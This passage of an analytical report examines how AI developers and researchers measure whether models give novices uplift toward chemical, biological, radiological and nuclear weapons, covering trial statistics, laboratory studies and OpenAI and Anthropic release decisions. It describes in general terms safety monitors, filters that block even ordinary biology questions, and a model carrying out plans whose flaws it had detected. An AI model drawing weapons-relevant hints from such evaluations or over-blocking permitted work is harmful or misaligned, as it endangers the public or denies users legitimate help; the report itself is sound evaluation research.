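The model gave expert-level instruction about as often in the chemical domain as in the radiological one, but the team found material uplift only in the radiological domain. The ratings alone gave no reason to treat the two domains differently.

These ratings were better evidence than most expert questioning produces. The graders used a written scale and rated help the model had given to novices, so their own knowledge had not shaped the questions. If graders working under these conditions can't distinguish a domain with material uplift from one without, an expert is unlikely to do so from a free conversation with the model.

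There are several possible reasons for the difference. Participants in the chemical domain may have found equally good instructions with a search engine. They may have had an expert-level answer and used it poorly, or the model's good explanations may have covered stages that weren't limiting the plans' quality. The model may also have improved the chemical plans in a trial too small to detect it, which would be a failure of the trial rather than of the ratings. The published results don't settle which of these explanations is right.

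The ratings may still help with screening. The one domain with material uplift had one of the two highest shares of expert-level instruction, and the domain with the lowest share showed the least uplift. With only four domains, this could easily be a coincidence. Gupta and colleagues conclude that such a model should now be expected to give expert-level instruction, and that this doesn't distinguish one domain from another.

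The automated test of instruction distinguished the domains even less. It counted a conversation as scientific instruction if a reply contained at least one instructional term, such as "steps", and one scientific term, such as "gram", so a bread recipe might well qualify. Between 96% and 98% of the plans made with the model involved at least one such conversation.

### Weaknesses in the Amazon trial

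The nuclear scenario involved acquiring enough material for one weapon and smuggling it across a border. This is a sensible test, since nuclear security experts consider material the main obstacle. But nobody had to design a weapon, so the lack of meaningful uplift doesn't show whether the model could help with design.

Nobody carried out the plans, so a plan could have scored higher by looking better without being more workable. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with models were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists. OpenAI had noticed something similar in 2024 and questioned whether its higher completeness scores reflected better answers or just longer ones. If graders favor longer plans, the trials would overstate uplift. The style could also show graders which plans were written with the model, even after staff removed remarks that made it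 obvious.

The revisionist comparison has a more basic problem, which is that no group revised its plans without the model. The crossover group had four more hours and a night's sleep, as well as the model, when it revised its plans. Chemical plans improved on some operational measures after revision, but they might have improved without any AI. In at least one domain, the generative and revisionist comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions, so having the model did not always make a plan better.

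It is also unclear how the radiological domain satisfied the published rule. The rule required both comparisons to pass, but in the written results the team reports significant uplift only for radiological plans written from scratch, and in its recommendations it refers only to generative uplift. Either the revised plans also passed and the team left this out of the text, or it applied a less demanding rule than the one it published.

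The criterion based on past plots set a threshold that varied widely by domain. For delivering the weapon, it was 55% for chemical plans, 26% for biological and 7% for radiological. The radiological plans passed with an average of 23%, which would have failed in both of the other domains. The radiological threshold was low because only 3 of 42 known radiological plots had ended with the use of a weapon. The criterion also doesn't include a comparison with people who lacked the model, so passing it isn't evidence of uplift.

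The team calls the study a randomised trial in its summary table, but in describing the assignment it says only that staff tried to balance the groups by experience with language models. The team also writes that people without the model "instead" had a search engine, which suggests that people with the model may not have had one. If so, the trial compared the model with a search engine and may have understated how much the model adds when people have both.

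The published totals don't all agree. The groups add up to 531 people, but the paper reports 527. It also lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, which makes 78, but elsewhere gives a total of 67. The second discrepancy disappears if the 11 radiological experts and the 11 nuclear experts were the same people, and the paper says that these panels largely overlapped. The difference of four participants is too small to matter much, though an explanation would be useful.

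Finally, Amazon tested its own model. Four of the authors work for an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, and the rest worked for Amazon during the study. Each condition in the rule for material uplift makes it less likely that a developer will have to report any. Amazon did report material uplift in one domain. However, the paper gives no scores or participant numbers for the retest that cleared the altered model, so readers cannot check that result.

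### What a trial of this size can miss

The power of a trial is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size, if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the smallest effect that a trial can detect with 80% power at the 5% level is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 46 nuclear plans written with the model and 89 written without it, the answer is about 0.5. A gain of that size would lift the average participant above 69% of the people without the model.

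The same method, with a small adjustment for the smaller groups, gives these figures for the earlier trials:

| Trial | With the model | Without it | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 8 teams | 4 teams | 1.9 standard deviations |
| OpenAI, biologists or students | 25 people | 25 people | 0.8 standard deviations |
| Gupta and colleagues, nuclear | 46 people | 89 people | 0.5 standard deviations |

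These figures are for a single comparison, but most trials make many. If a model has no effect at all, 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction, which both OpenAI and Amazon used, limits this chance to 5% by dividing the 5% among the comparisons, so each of 20 comparisons is tested at the 0.25% level.

Each nuclear plan had four steps, and each step received three technical and two operational scores, for a total of 20 scores. If Amazon's team corrected for 20 comparisons, the 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.02 and the smallest detectable effect rises to 0.7 standard deviations.

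Suppose accuracy scores had a standard deviation of two points. A true gain of one point, the smallest the team would have called material, is then half a standard deviation. After the correction, the generative comparison would detect a gain of that size only about 39% of the time. The revisionist comparison also had to pass, which would lower the chance further. A model that improved several measures at once would be less likely to be missed, because the gain could show up on any of them. Amazon would have needed about twice as many people in each domain to bring the 39% back up to 80%.

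"No material uplift" in three domains therefore means that the trial didn't detect any under a demanding rule. This is good evidence against a very large gain in the quality of written plans, but the trial could have missed a material gain. The measured radiological gain, however, may be too high. That treatment group had only 35 people, so only a large measured difference could have met the rule, and small trials that find an effect tend to overestimate it.

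After its own trial, OpenAI objected more generally that the usual significance tests are mainly meant to prevent false positives, while in testing for dangerous capabilities a false negative may do much more harm. The tests help keep drug companies from selling useless pills, but a developer that misses an effect may release a model that helps someone kill people. The 5% threshold is a convention, and a developer could reasonably accept more false alarms to miss fewer real dangers, especially if an alarm only leads to a larger trial.

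Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that statistical power and formal hypothesis testing make no sense for uplift studies. After their small laboratory pilot, they recommended measuring success at many points and recording how people actually use the model. This would help explain why 69% expert-level instruction produced no detectable gain in the chemical domain. But whoever decides whether to release the model needs to know how a thousand other people would do, and can't learn that from a detailed description of ten. McCaslin and colleagues are more moderate and ask researchers to state what their study had the power to show. Reporting a confidence interval for each difference would largely meet this request, because readers could see which gains the trial has ruled out, which they can't learn from a "yes" or "no" verdict.

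### Control groups that already have AI

An uplift trial needs people who work without AI, and they are getting harder to find. Many search engines now put an AI-written summary above the results, so someone in the control group can get help from a model just by searching. McCaslin and colleagues mention this as a reason why control groups are less free of AI help than they were.

Suppose a model raises the average score from 4 to 5, which would just count as material on Amazon's scale. If 40% of the control group get the same help from their search engine, the control average rises to 4.4 and the measured gain falls to 0.6. That is below the threshold, even though the model is just as helpful as before. The trial would also need nearly three times as many people to detect the smaller gain with the same power.

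OpenAI threatened to disqualify anyone in its control groups who used generative AI, including AI features in search engines, and a supervisor watched the biologists' screens. Zhang and colleagues had their control participants use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary. The researchers couldn't rule out that people used a chatbot elsewhere, but most of the people who answered the written questions were hourly staff who gained nothing by cheating.

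Gupta and colleagues say that their control participants had a "traditional search engine", but not whether its AI features were off. If the features were on, the lack of material uplift in three domains means only that the model added little to a search engine with its own AI. This may partly explain why Amazon found so little uplift in biology when Zhang and colleagues found so much, though the trials also differed in their models, participants and tasks.

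Switching off the summaries doesn't remove all AI influence from a control group either. Some of the web pages its members read will have been written with a chatbot, and many members will have learned things from chatbots before the trial. About half of the students in OpenAI's trial, which was run by early 2024, were already using language models every day.

Researchers may not always need to keep AI out of the control group. A developer deciding whether to release one more model may want to know what it adds to the tools people already have, including AI search. A government that wants to know how much AI as a whole has helped would-be attackers needs a control group without AI.

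## Laboratory trials: whether people can do the work

In a physical trial, people have to do the work, so the advice has to work despite unfamiliar equipment, limited time and the users' own mistakes. People can run into problems that a written plan wouldn't show, such as a seized bolt during a motorcycle repair. The organisers can also measure what each person made instead of relying on a grader's opinion of what would have worked.

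Organisers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a stand-in task, a harmless one that needs some of the same skills. Biology has many such tasks, because people use much the same techniques on harmless microbes as on dangerous ones.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so safeguards were less likely to mask what the models could do.

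Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with almost no instructions. They had to find their own procedures and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together these represent the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

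The team had decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so, compared with five of the 76 without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account by the nonprofit that ran the trial, also gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
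| Measuring small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though the difference in growing cells came close (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues nevertheless write that the models improved performance on that task. People with models succeeded about six days earlier, and among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference. This is suggestive, but excluding people after random assignment can bias a comparison if access to the models affected who kept coming. The team also did not correct for testing several tasks.

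The results for desk work were very different. When Zhang and colleagues gave novices models about as old as those in the laboratory trials, the novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks more than tripled.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants without models became more confident that models would have helped them, while those with models became less confident that the models helped.

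### How much uplift the result leaves possible

The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with the models. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.052 × 0.948/77 + 0.066 × 0.934/76) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval from 8.8 points lower to 6.1 points higher. This formula is rough when so few people succeed, and a method better suited to small numbers widens the interval to about 10 points lower and 7 points higher.

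The trial is therefore good evidence against the gain of 21.6 percentage points that the team had planned for. It is also evidence against a gain of ten points, the size that Amazon's team treated as material for estimates of likelihood. But it leaves open a gain of 6.1 points. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, that gain would nearly double the number who succeed, from 66 to 127 in every 1,000 who try. The choice between measuring uplift in percentage points and as a ratio therefore matters a great deal when success is rare.

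The outcomes of one or two people can also reverse the result. If two more participants in the group with models had finished, that group would have been ahead, at 7.8%.

Because so few people finished, the team later combined all five tasks in a statistical model that it had not planned in advance. The model estimates that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). This is above 1, even though fewer people with AI finished them, because the model also uses the other results. The estimated probability that AI helps at least somewhat on a typical task is 85.5%. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, but the data are compatible with anything from a moderate loss to more than a doubling of the success rate.

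Even a clear gain would have applied to only part of the threat chain, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. Active Site also considers the virus used in the trial simpler to make than influenza.

### What the experts had expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before showing them the outcome. The median forecast was that 12% of the trial's participants would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with models.

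The 17 virologists in the survey were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8% and 16%. With so few people in each group, the ranking could be partly luck. Still, the virologists' main error was overestimating unaided novices, by more than fourfold. Judging uplift requires knowing how well novices do unaided, and questioning a model cannot establish that.

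The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without. Given that result, their median estimate of the chance of a very damaging human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Novices may have failed because they lacked tacit knowledge or because the models' advice misled them. Better advice from newer models would fix the second problem more easily than the first. The DNA task at first seemed to show a lack of skill, because 56 of the people with models appeared to have requested the right pieces of DNA but only 12 completed the task.

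*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a closer analysis of the notebooks and chats by RAND and the nonprofit SecureBio. Many participants had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and another four used a wrong method. Only 29 people had started the practical work with a choice that could succeed. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the 21% success rate in the original count.

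Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, gave a similar explanation in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. He said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

The 41% may be too high an estimate for everyone else, because the people who recognised good advice, or asked well enough to get it, may also have been better in the laboratory. Bad advice about DNA can't explain why only 18% of the people with models produced the virus, because the organisers supplied the DNA for that task ready-made. Other bad advice or the participants' lack of practice might explain it.

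Jia, Bostock and Mak, also from SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. The cell-growing results partly support this. Specialists had thought the task difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the novices managed it with only the internet.

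### Description or hypothesis tests

Romero-Severson and colleagues had already run a much smaller randomised laboratory trial of uplift at Los Alamos and published it in December 2025, although Hindustan Times called the larger trial the first. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a procedure that took three days. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, and five had only the internet.

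Three people with the model and one without it finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without it. A final chemical test confirmed the protein for three people with the model and two without it.

With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap as large as three to one in the model's favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also gave brief help to people who were stuck, so the later totals partly reflect that help.

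Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer detailed description to hypothesis tests because, they argue, people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They also think regulators don't currently face a single yes-or-no decision that needs an unambiguous answer. A record of people's mistakes could suggest safeguards, such as refusing to explain how to operate particular equipment.

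Their study also shows that this approach can produce results that support opposing views. Someone who thinks the model is dangerous can cite three successes against one, while someone who disagrees can cite three against two. Both figures are correct, and the researchers had not set a rule in advance for which should count.

The larger trial avoided the same problem because the team registered its main outcome in advance, so readers know which result to judge it by. People with models did worse on the full sequence but better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps (Active Site, which divides the work differently, reports 16 of 17). The step results are weaker evidence of uplift than the count suggests because the steps are not independent. Someone who never starts a task is missing from every later step, so one small difference at the beginning can appear many times.

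The argument from human variety doesn't seem right either. Random assignment and statistical tests exist because people vary, and greater variety is a reason to recruit more people. Romero-Severson and colleagues do recommend larger groups for some purposes. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up on the model after a recent failure, they suggest giving the model to about 100 people, to catch successes that occur about 1% of the time. A group of 100 would have a 63% chance of producing at least one such success. That would show that success with the model is possible, but comparing the success rate with the baseline would take far more people.

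They are right, however, that a test of one outcome can't show why that outcome occurred. The main result of the larger trial couldn't have shown that people were using the wrong DNA. Researchers found that out because the team had kept notebooks and chat records. A trial can fix one outcome and threshold in advance and still record everything else.

The two studies also had opposite problems with difficulty. Romero-Severson and colleagues found their task too easy and recommend one that almost nobody in the control group can complete. The larger trial used a task that hard, but nearly everyone with models failed too. Ideally, people could complete the task only with a model's help, but such a task is difficult to design before anyone knows how much the model helps.

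### Trials with 2026 models

As of November 2026, no published physical trial appears to have involved people using 2026 models. Rodriguez and colleagues still describe such trials as yet to come. Unpublished ones may exist, since Signature Science (2026), a contractor, says it designs tests of biological and chemical laboratory uplift.

One reason for the gap is that trials take a long time. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Developers released four new leading models during the trial.

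Most available evidence on newer models comes from tests without human participants. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025, and that they handle poorly written questions better. These improvements make greater uplift plausible. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks on interpreting raw laboratory data. These tasks could likewise track the quality of advice, but not whether a novice can use it.

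Choosing what to do next still seems difficult for the models. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 40.5%. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed. An expert might give such a hint without noticing, but a novice probably wouldn't know what hint to give.

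Users may improve as well as models. METR points out that a trial measures both together, and that 40% of the people with models in 2025 never uploaded an image, though it isn't clear that uploading one would have helped. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected only 7% of people with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat. A trial of the same size could easily miss even a much larger change. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

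### Harmless stand-ins for nuclear work

Building a nuclear weapon involves no close equivalent to these biological tasks. Giving participants a harmless substitute for fissile material would remove the main obstacle. Much of the remaining work takes a large organisation and several years, which a trial of students working alone for eight weeks can't reproduce. Secrecy would also limit what the judges could report.

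Ordinary engineering could still stand in for some of the skills involved, though nobody seems to have published a trial that uses it this way. Three possibilities are:

- Novices could machine a part from an awkward but harmless metal, working from drawings. A measuring machine would check the dimensions.
- Small teams could run a model chemical plant with harmless salts and try to keep the product pure for a week. A laboratory would test the samples.
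- Engineers could rebuild an obsolete scientific instrument from incomplete records, to see whether a model helps them recover the original builders' tacit knowledge.

Such tasks could meet most of the criteria that Romero-Severson and colleagues set for a good stand-in. The tasks would be reasonably safe with normal workshop precautions, and the organisers could use instruments to grade the results. They could also divide the work into stages and give anyone who failed one stage a finished part for the next.

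The tasks' main weakness would be their limited resemblance to the real work. If people with a model machined better parts, the trial would show that the model helps with machining, but nobody could convert that gain into a probability of building a weapon. A precise result of no gain might be more useful, because a model that can't help people with ordinary metal and complete drawings is unlikely to help them much with the harder version of the same job.

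## How developers use expert judgement in release decisions

Developers seldom wait for a large trial before releasing a model, because new models can come out faster than such trials finish. When they decide whether to release it, they usually have some test scores, the opinions of a few experts and perhaps the results of a small trial.

### The costs of the two mistakes

Suppose a mechanic suspects that a motorcycle's brake line is cracked but can't find the crack. He will probably tell the owner not to ride until he has replaced the line. The owner loses an afternoon and the price of a hose if the mechanic is wrong, but may die if the mechanic says nothing and the line fails.

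A developer that is unsure whether a model is dangerous can weigh the harm from a false alarm against the harm from a missed danger. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a missed danger. Adding safeguards is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F/(F + M). If a missed danger is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards at any probability above 1%.

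With a cutoff that low, an expert's verdict may not matter. In the earlier example, an alarmed verdict raised the probability of material uplift from 10% to 14%, and a calm one lowered it to 3%. Both are above the 1% cutoff, so the developer should add safeguards either way. The verdict would change the decision only if a missed danger were between about 6 and 36 times as bad as a false alarm. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the ratio is probably much higher. But the formula assumes that the safeguards work perfectly, so it overstates their value.

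A developer that acts on such low probabilities hasn't shown that its model gives material uplift. To show that, it would need a comparison with the baseline in which the whole confidence interval lies above the threshold for material uplift, and to rule it out, the whole interval would have to lie below that threshold. A company could honestly say "we cannot rule it out" without having tested anything.

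A developer's statement is more informative when it explains which argument for safety has failed. Expert questioning is good at showing such failures. If the argument was that the model didn't know enough to be dangerous, a few correct, hazardous answers refute it.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it used stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model provided the level of uplift covered by its policy.

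### OpenAI's "High" rating for ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company treats the product as "High" in biology and chemistry, a level it defines as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It acknowledges that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this.

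OpenAI's reason, which is a good argument for caution, was that its earlier models had already been very close to the High threshold. Recent improvements might each look minor, but together they could take a model over it.

On an automated test of 350 questions about virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%. On another, with 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than the other models but worse than the median of 19 PhD scientists.

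OpenAI invited seven specialists to spend three to five hours each testing a version of the model that had no refusal training. They gave it an average of about 7.7 out of 10 for success on the tasks they tried. But they thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience, whereas OpenAI's threshold is about novices. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

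Only one of the tests compared people with and without ChatGPT agent. Contractors with a scientific or technical background outside biology took two one-hour quizzes, one about a toxin and one about a bacterium. For one quiz they had search engines but no language model, and for the other they had the agent. Each group had between 33 and 48 people.

| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
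| Toxin | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Bacterium | 37.8% | 36.9% |

OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect, but the published confidence intervals imply that the true difference on the toxin quiz could be anywhere from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 15. That range includes a gain of 10 points, the size that Amazon's team later treated as material. The contractors used the product with its safeguards on, so the quizzes are weak evidence of what the model itself could do. OpenAI reported the quizzes among its tests of the safeguards, which seems right.

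The High rating rested on expert judgement and the trend across models, because neither the automated tests nor the trial had shown that the agent would help a novice enough to justify the rating. Fortune (2025) nonetheless treated the rating as a finding, reporting that it "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for choosing the rating without definitive evidence. OpenAI later gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason.

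The rating required OpenAI to add safeguards, including a monitor that looks for dangerous biological content. On a deliberately difficult test set, about 35% of what the monitor flagged was acceptable, and it missed about 16% of the dangerous content. OpenAI says it chose to accept more false alarms so that the monitor would miss less.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic published a system card in June 2026 for a single model with two names. Claude Fable 5 is the public version, with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 is a less restricted version for vetted partners. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

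- **CB-1:** the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
- **CB-2:** the model can replace the rare human expertise that is the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judged that it did not cross CB-2. It also wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is compatible with the CB-2 judgement because Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up a team of weapons experts and materially raise its chance of success, but could not replace most of the experts.

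Whether replacement is the right threshold is less clear. According to the website allthings.how, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 was the ability to significantly help moderately resourced teams with expert support. If that is accurate, Mythos 5 seems to have crossed the older threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among recent changes to its policy.

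The new wording may describe the danger better. Anthropic also gave Fable 5 new biological safeguards, even though it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. But a threshold constrains a developer less if the developer can rewrite it between models.

### The evidence about Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic asked internal and external experts to probe the model and score it on fixed scales, which is close to structured expert probing. It also ran three exercises:

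| Exercise | People with the model | People without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel chemical agents | 7 chemists with PhDs | 3 chemists with PhDs | Moderate uplift overall |
| Catastrophic biological scenario | 5 teams of three | None | Teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but all plans had critical gaps |
| Protecting a crop from an engineered disease | 6 biologists with PhDs, each paired with an AI specialist | None | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |

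Anthropic calls the first two exercises uplift trials, but only the first had a comparison group. A trial comparing seven people with three has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 2.2 standard deviations. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the comparison group without giving either group's scores or a statistical test.

Anthropic considered the crop exercise its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might have crossed CB-2, because access to the model seemed to have cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But nobody measured how large that advantage was without the model. If all six teams were equally good, the generalists would still take the top two places by chance one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with a newer model and five biologists, the specialists did slightly better.

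The automated tests mostly made the model look dangerous. It scored 0.56 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where the experts' average was 0.22. In a biological design task, its average prediction score was above the 90th percentile of scores from 57 skilled people.

The verdict that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 depended mainly on the observations of people who worked with it. They found that it rarely had original ideas, made over-optimistic plans and sometimes carried out plans whose flaws it had detected. Anthropic also gave less weight to the high test scores because AI systems tend to do worse in real work than in tests.

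Here Anthropic uses expert questioning to show that an ability is absent, which is the method's weakest use. Anthropic expects that better tools and prompting could fix some of the faults the experts found, such as invented citations, though it doesn't say this of the two weaknesses it considered most important. It also argues that getting the best out of the model takes a lot of scientific and AI expertise. This lessens the concern about novices, but CB-2 is about well-resourced teams, which are the most likely to have that expertise.

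Anthropic applied a different burden of proof to each threshold. For CB-1, it assumed the model had crossed it unless there was compelling evidence otherwise. When Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a virology task, below both the 0.80 benchmark and an earlier model's score, Anthropic attributed the low score to shorter answers and did not treat it as reassuring. For CB-2, high scores were not enough to show that the model had crossed the threshold.

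The safeguards are also least useful against the actors who may gain most from the model. Anthropic thinks a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the model without its safeguards, for instance by stealing its parameters, but doesn't believe such states are prioritising this. For everyone else, Fable 5 passes questions that trigger its biology filter to an older, weaker model.

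### Later decisions in 2026

At first the filter caught a great deal of ordinary biology, and thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes the range of questions that triggered it as "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic said at launch that it chose wide coverage so it could release the model sooner. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August the company cut the number of blocks by about 85% but kept them for work such as virology and toxicology. Such a precaution is easier to defend because the developer can relax it later.

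In July, Anthropic had reached the same two verdicts about Claude Opus 5, which it released with less restrictive biology filters. Opus 5 looked marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology, so thezvi asked in *Claude Opus 5* why Fable 5 needed stricter filters. Anthropic attributed the difference to weaknesses in Opus 5, such as over-engineering its designs. That may be true, but it means the level of protection depended on a judgement about weaknesses that the test scores didn't capture.

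The next card, on 1 September, covered Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic published the scale its experts used for uplift, from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Nobody has yet given a model a 4. Of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two gave it a 3 (comparable to a knowledgeable specialist) and the third gave it a 0. The biology experts' median was 2.

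With three chemists, one score makes a large difference. They gave scores of 3, 3 and 0, so using the average of 2 instead of the median of 3 could lower the model's rating from "expert-level" guidance to the level below. The third chemist may have been stricter, asked different questions or received worse answers from the model. Anthropic concluded that the ratings as a whole were comparable to those for Mythos 5.

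Anthropic's summary of that card is also more definite than the detailed assessment. In the summary, the company judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", but later in the card it writes that this is difficult to say with full confidence, and that it had treated earlier models as having these capabilities as a precaution. A journalist who read only the summary could easily repeat Fortune's mistake.

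Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Anthropic treated it as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had counted against CB-2. This verdict depends partly on the earlier one, so any mistakes in the earlier verdict could carry over. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5, which made this decision more cautious than the one about Opus 5.

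### Thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons

None of these decisions depended on nuclear or radiological weapons capability. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI assessed biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Within biology and chemistry, it prioritized biology because biological threats could be more severe, and used the biology results as an indicator for both.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 still had a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In June 2026, the company's two weapons thresholds covered only chemical and biological weapons. A separate threshold concerns AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields that include weapons development. That threshold might in principle apply to nuclear design, but not to a model that helps someone smuggle radioactive material. Amazon's team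 set thresholds for all four domains in its trial.

A developer might leave nuclear weapons out of its capability thresholds because fissile material is the main obstacle to building them, and because a threshold is hard to test when the correct answers are secret. These reasons are weaker for radiological weapons, which don't need a nuclear explosion. Amazon's pre-release model also gave material uplift only in the radiological domain.

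If Anthropic got the same result, neither of its weapons thresholds would require it to respond. It could still choose to respond, as it did when it built the nuclear classifier with the NNSA, but outsiders would have no published standard for judging whether the response was adequate.

### Developers as judges of their own models

Developers have advantages as testers because they can use versions of a model without safeguards, know how to get good performance out of it, and can add protections before public release. If they had to wait for proof of uplift before adding protections, they would release some dangerous models without them. Expert judgement is a sound basis for precaution because a false alarm usually does far less harm than a missed danger.

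The complaint against developers is that they choose the experts and the questions, interpret the results, and then profit from the release. OpenAI invited its seven specialists and supplied the queries that American and British government testers used on its biological safeguards. Some of Anthropic's testers were its own staff, and the experts who guided Mythos 5 towards catastrophic scenarios also graded how feasible those scenarios were. An Anthropic official makes the company's final determination.

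Outside testers reduce this problem. When the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio questioned ChatGPT agent, two of its virologists spent about 10 hours on it and concluded that it offered a clearer pathway to harm than earlier models. OpenAI published this finding even though it was unflattering. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design, which had also run the crop exercise, among the external evaluators. However, METR's published findings in the card for Mythos 5.1 concerned AI research, not weapons. The developer also still decides whom to invite and how much access to give them.

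A company that rates its own model as dangerous accepts extra costs, so the conflict of interest casts less doubt on that verdict than on a reassuring one. The difference is modest, because a "High" rating also advertises a powerful product, and both OpenAI and Anthropic released their models anyway. A reassuring verdict such as "CB-2 not crossed" deserves closer scrutiny, especially when it depends on a few experts and the company has recently changed the threshold.

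Precaution can also reduce the pressure to find out whether a model gives uplift. Anthropic says that once it has the necessary protections in place, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold. This saves effort that may be better spent on testing the safeguards. But a developer could keep treating new models as dangerous without ever running a trial large enough to show whether any of them is.

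## What a rigorous evaluation would require

Many weaknesses in existing evaluations come from choices testers made late or never stated, such as who the attacker is and how large a gain would matter. A rigorous evaluation makes and states those choices first. It then uses expert questioning to find possible dangers, a controlled trial to measure uplift, and independent reviewers to check both. Published guides cover parts of this process, but none covers all of it for nuclear weapons.

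### Stating the claim

A testable claim specifies the actor, the task, the baseline and the part of the threat chain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for reporting a trial's result, with blanks for the participants, task, kind of AI access, comparison group, length of the study and size of the effect. Testers can also use the template to plan a trial. If they can't fill in every blank except the effect size beforehand, they don't yet know what the trial will measure.

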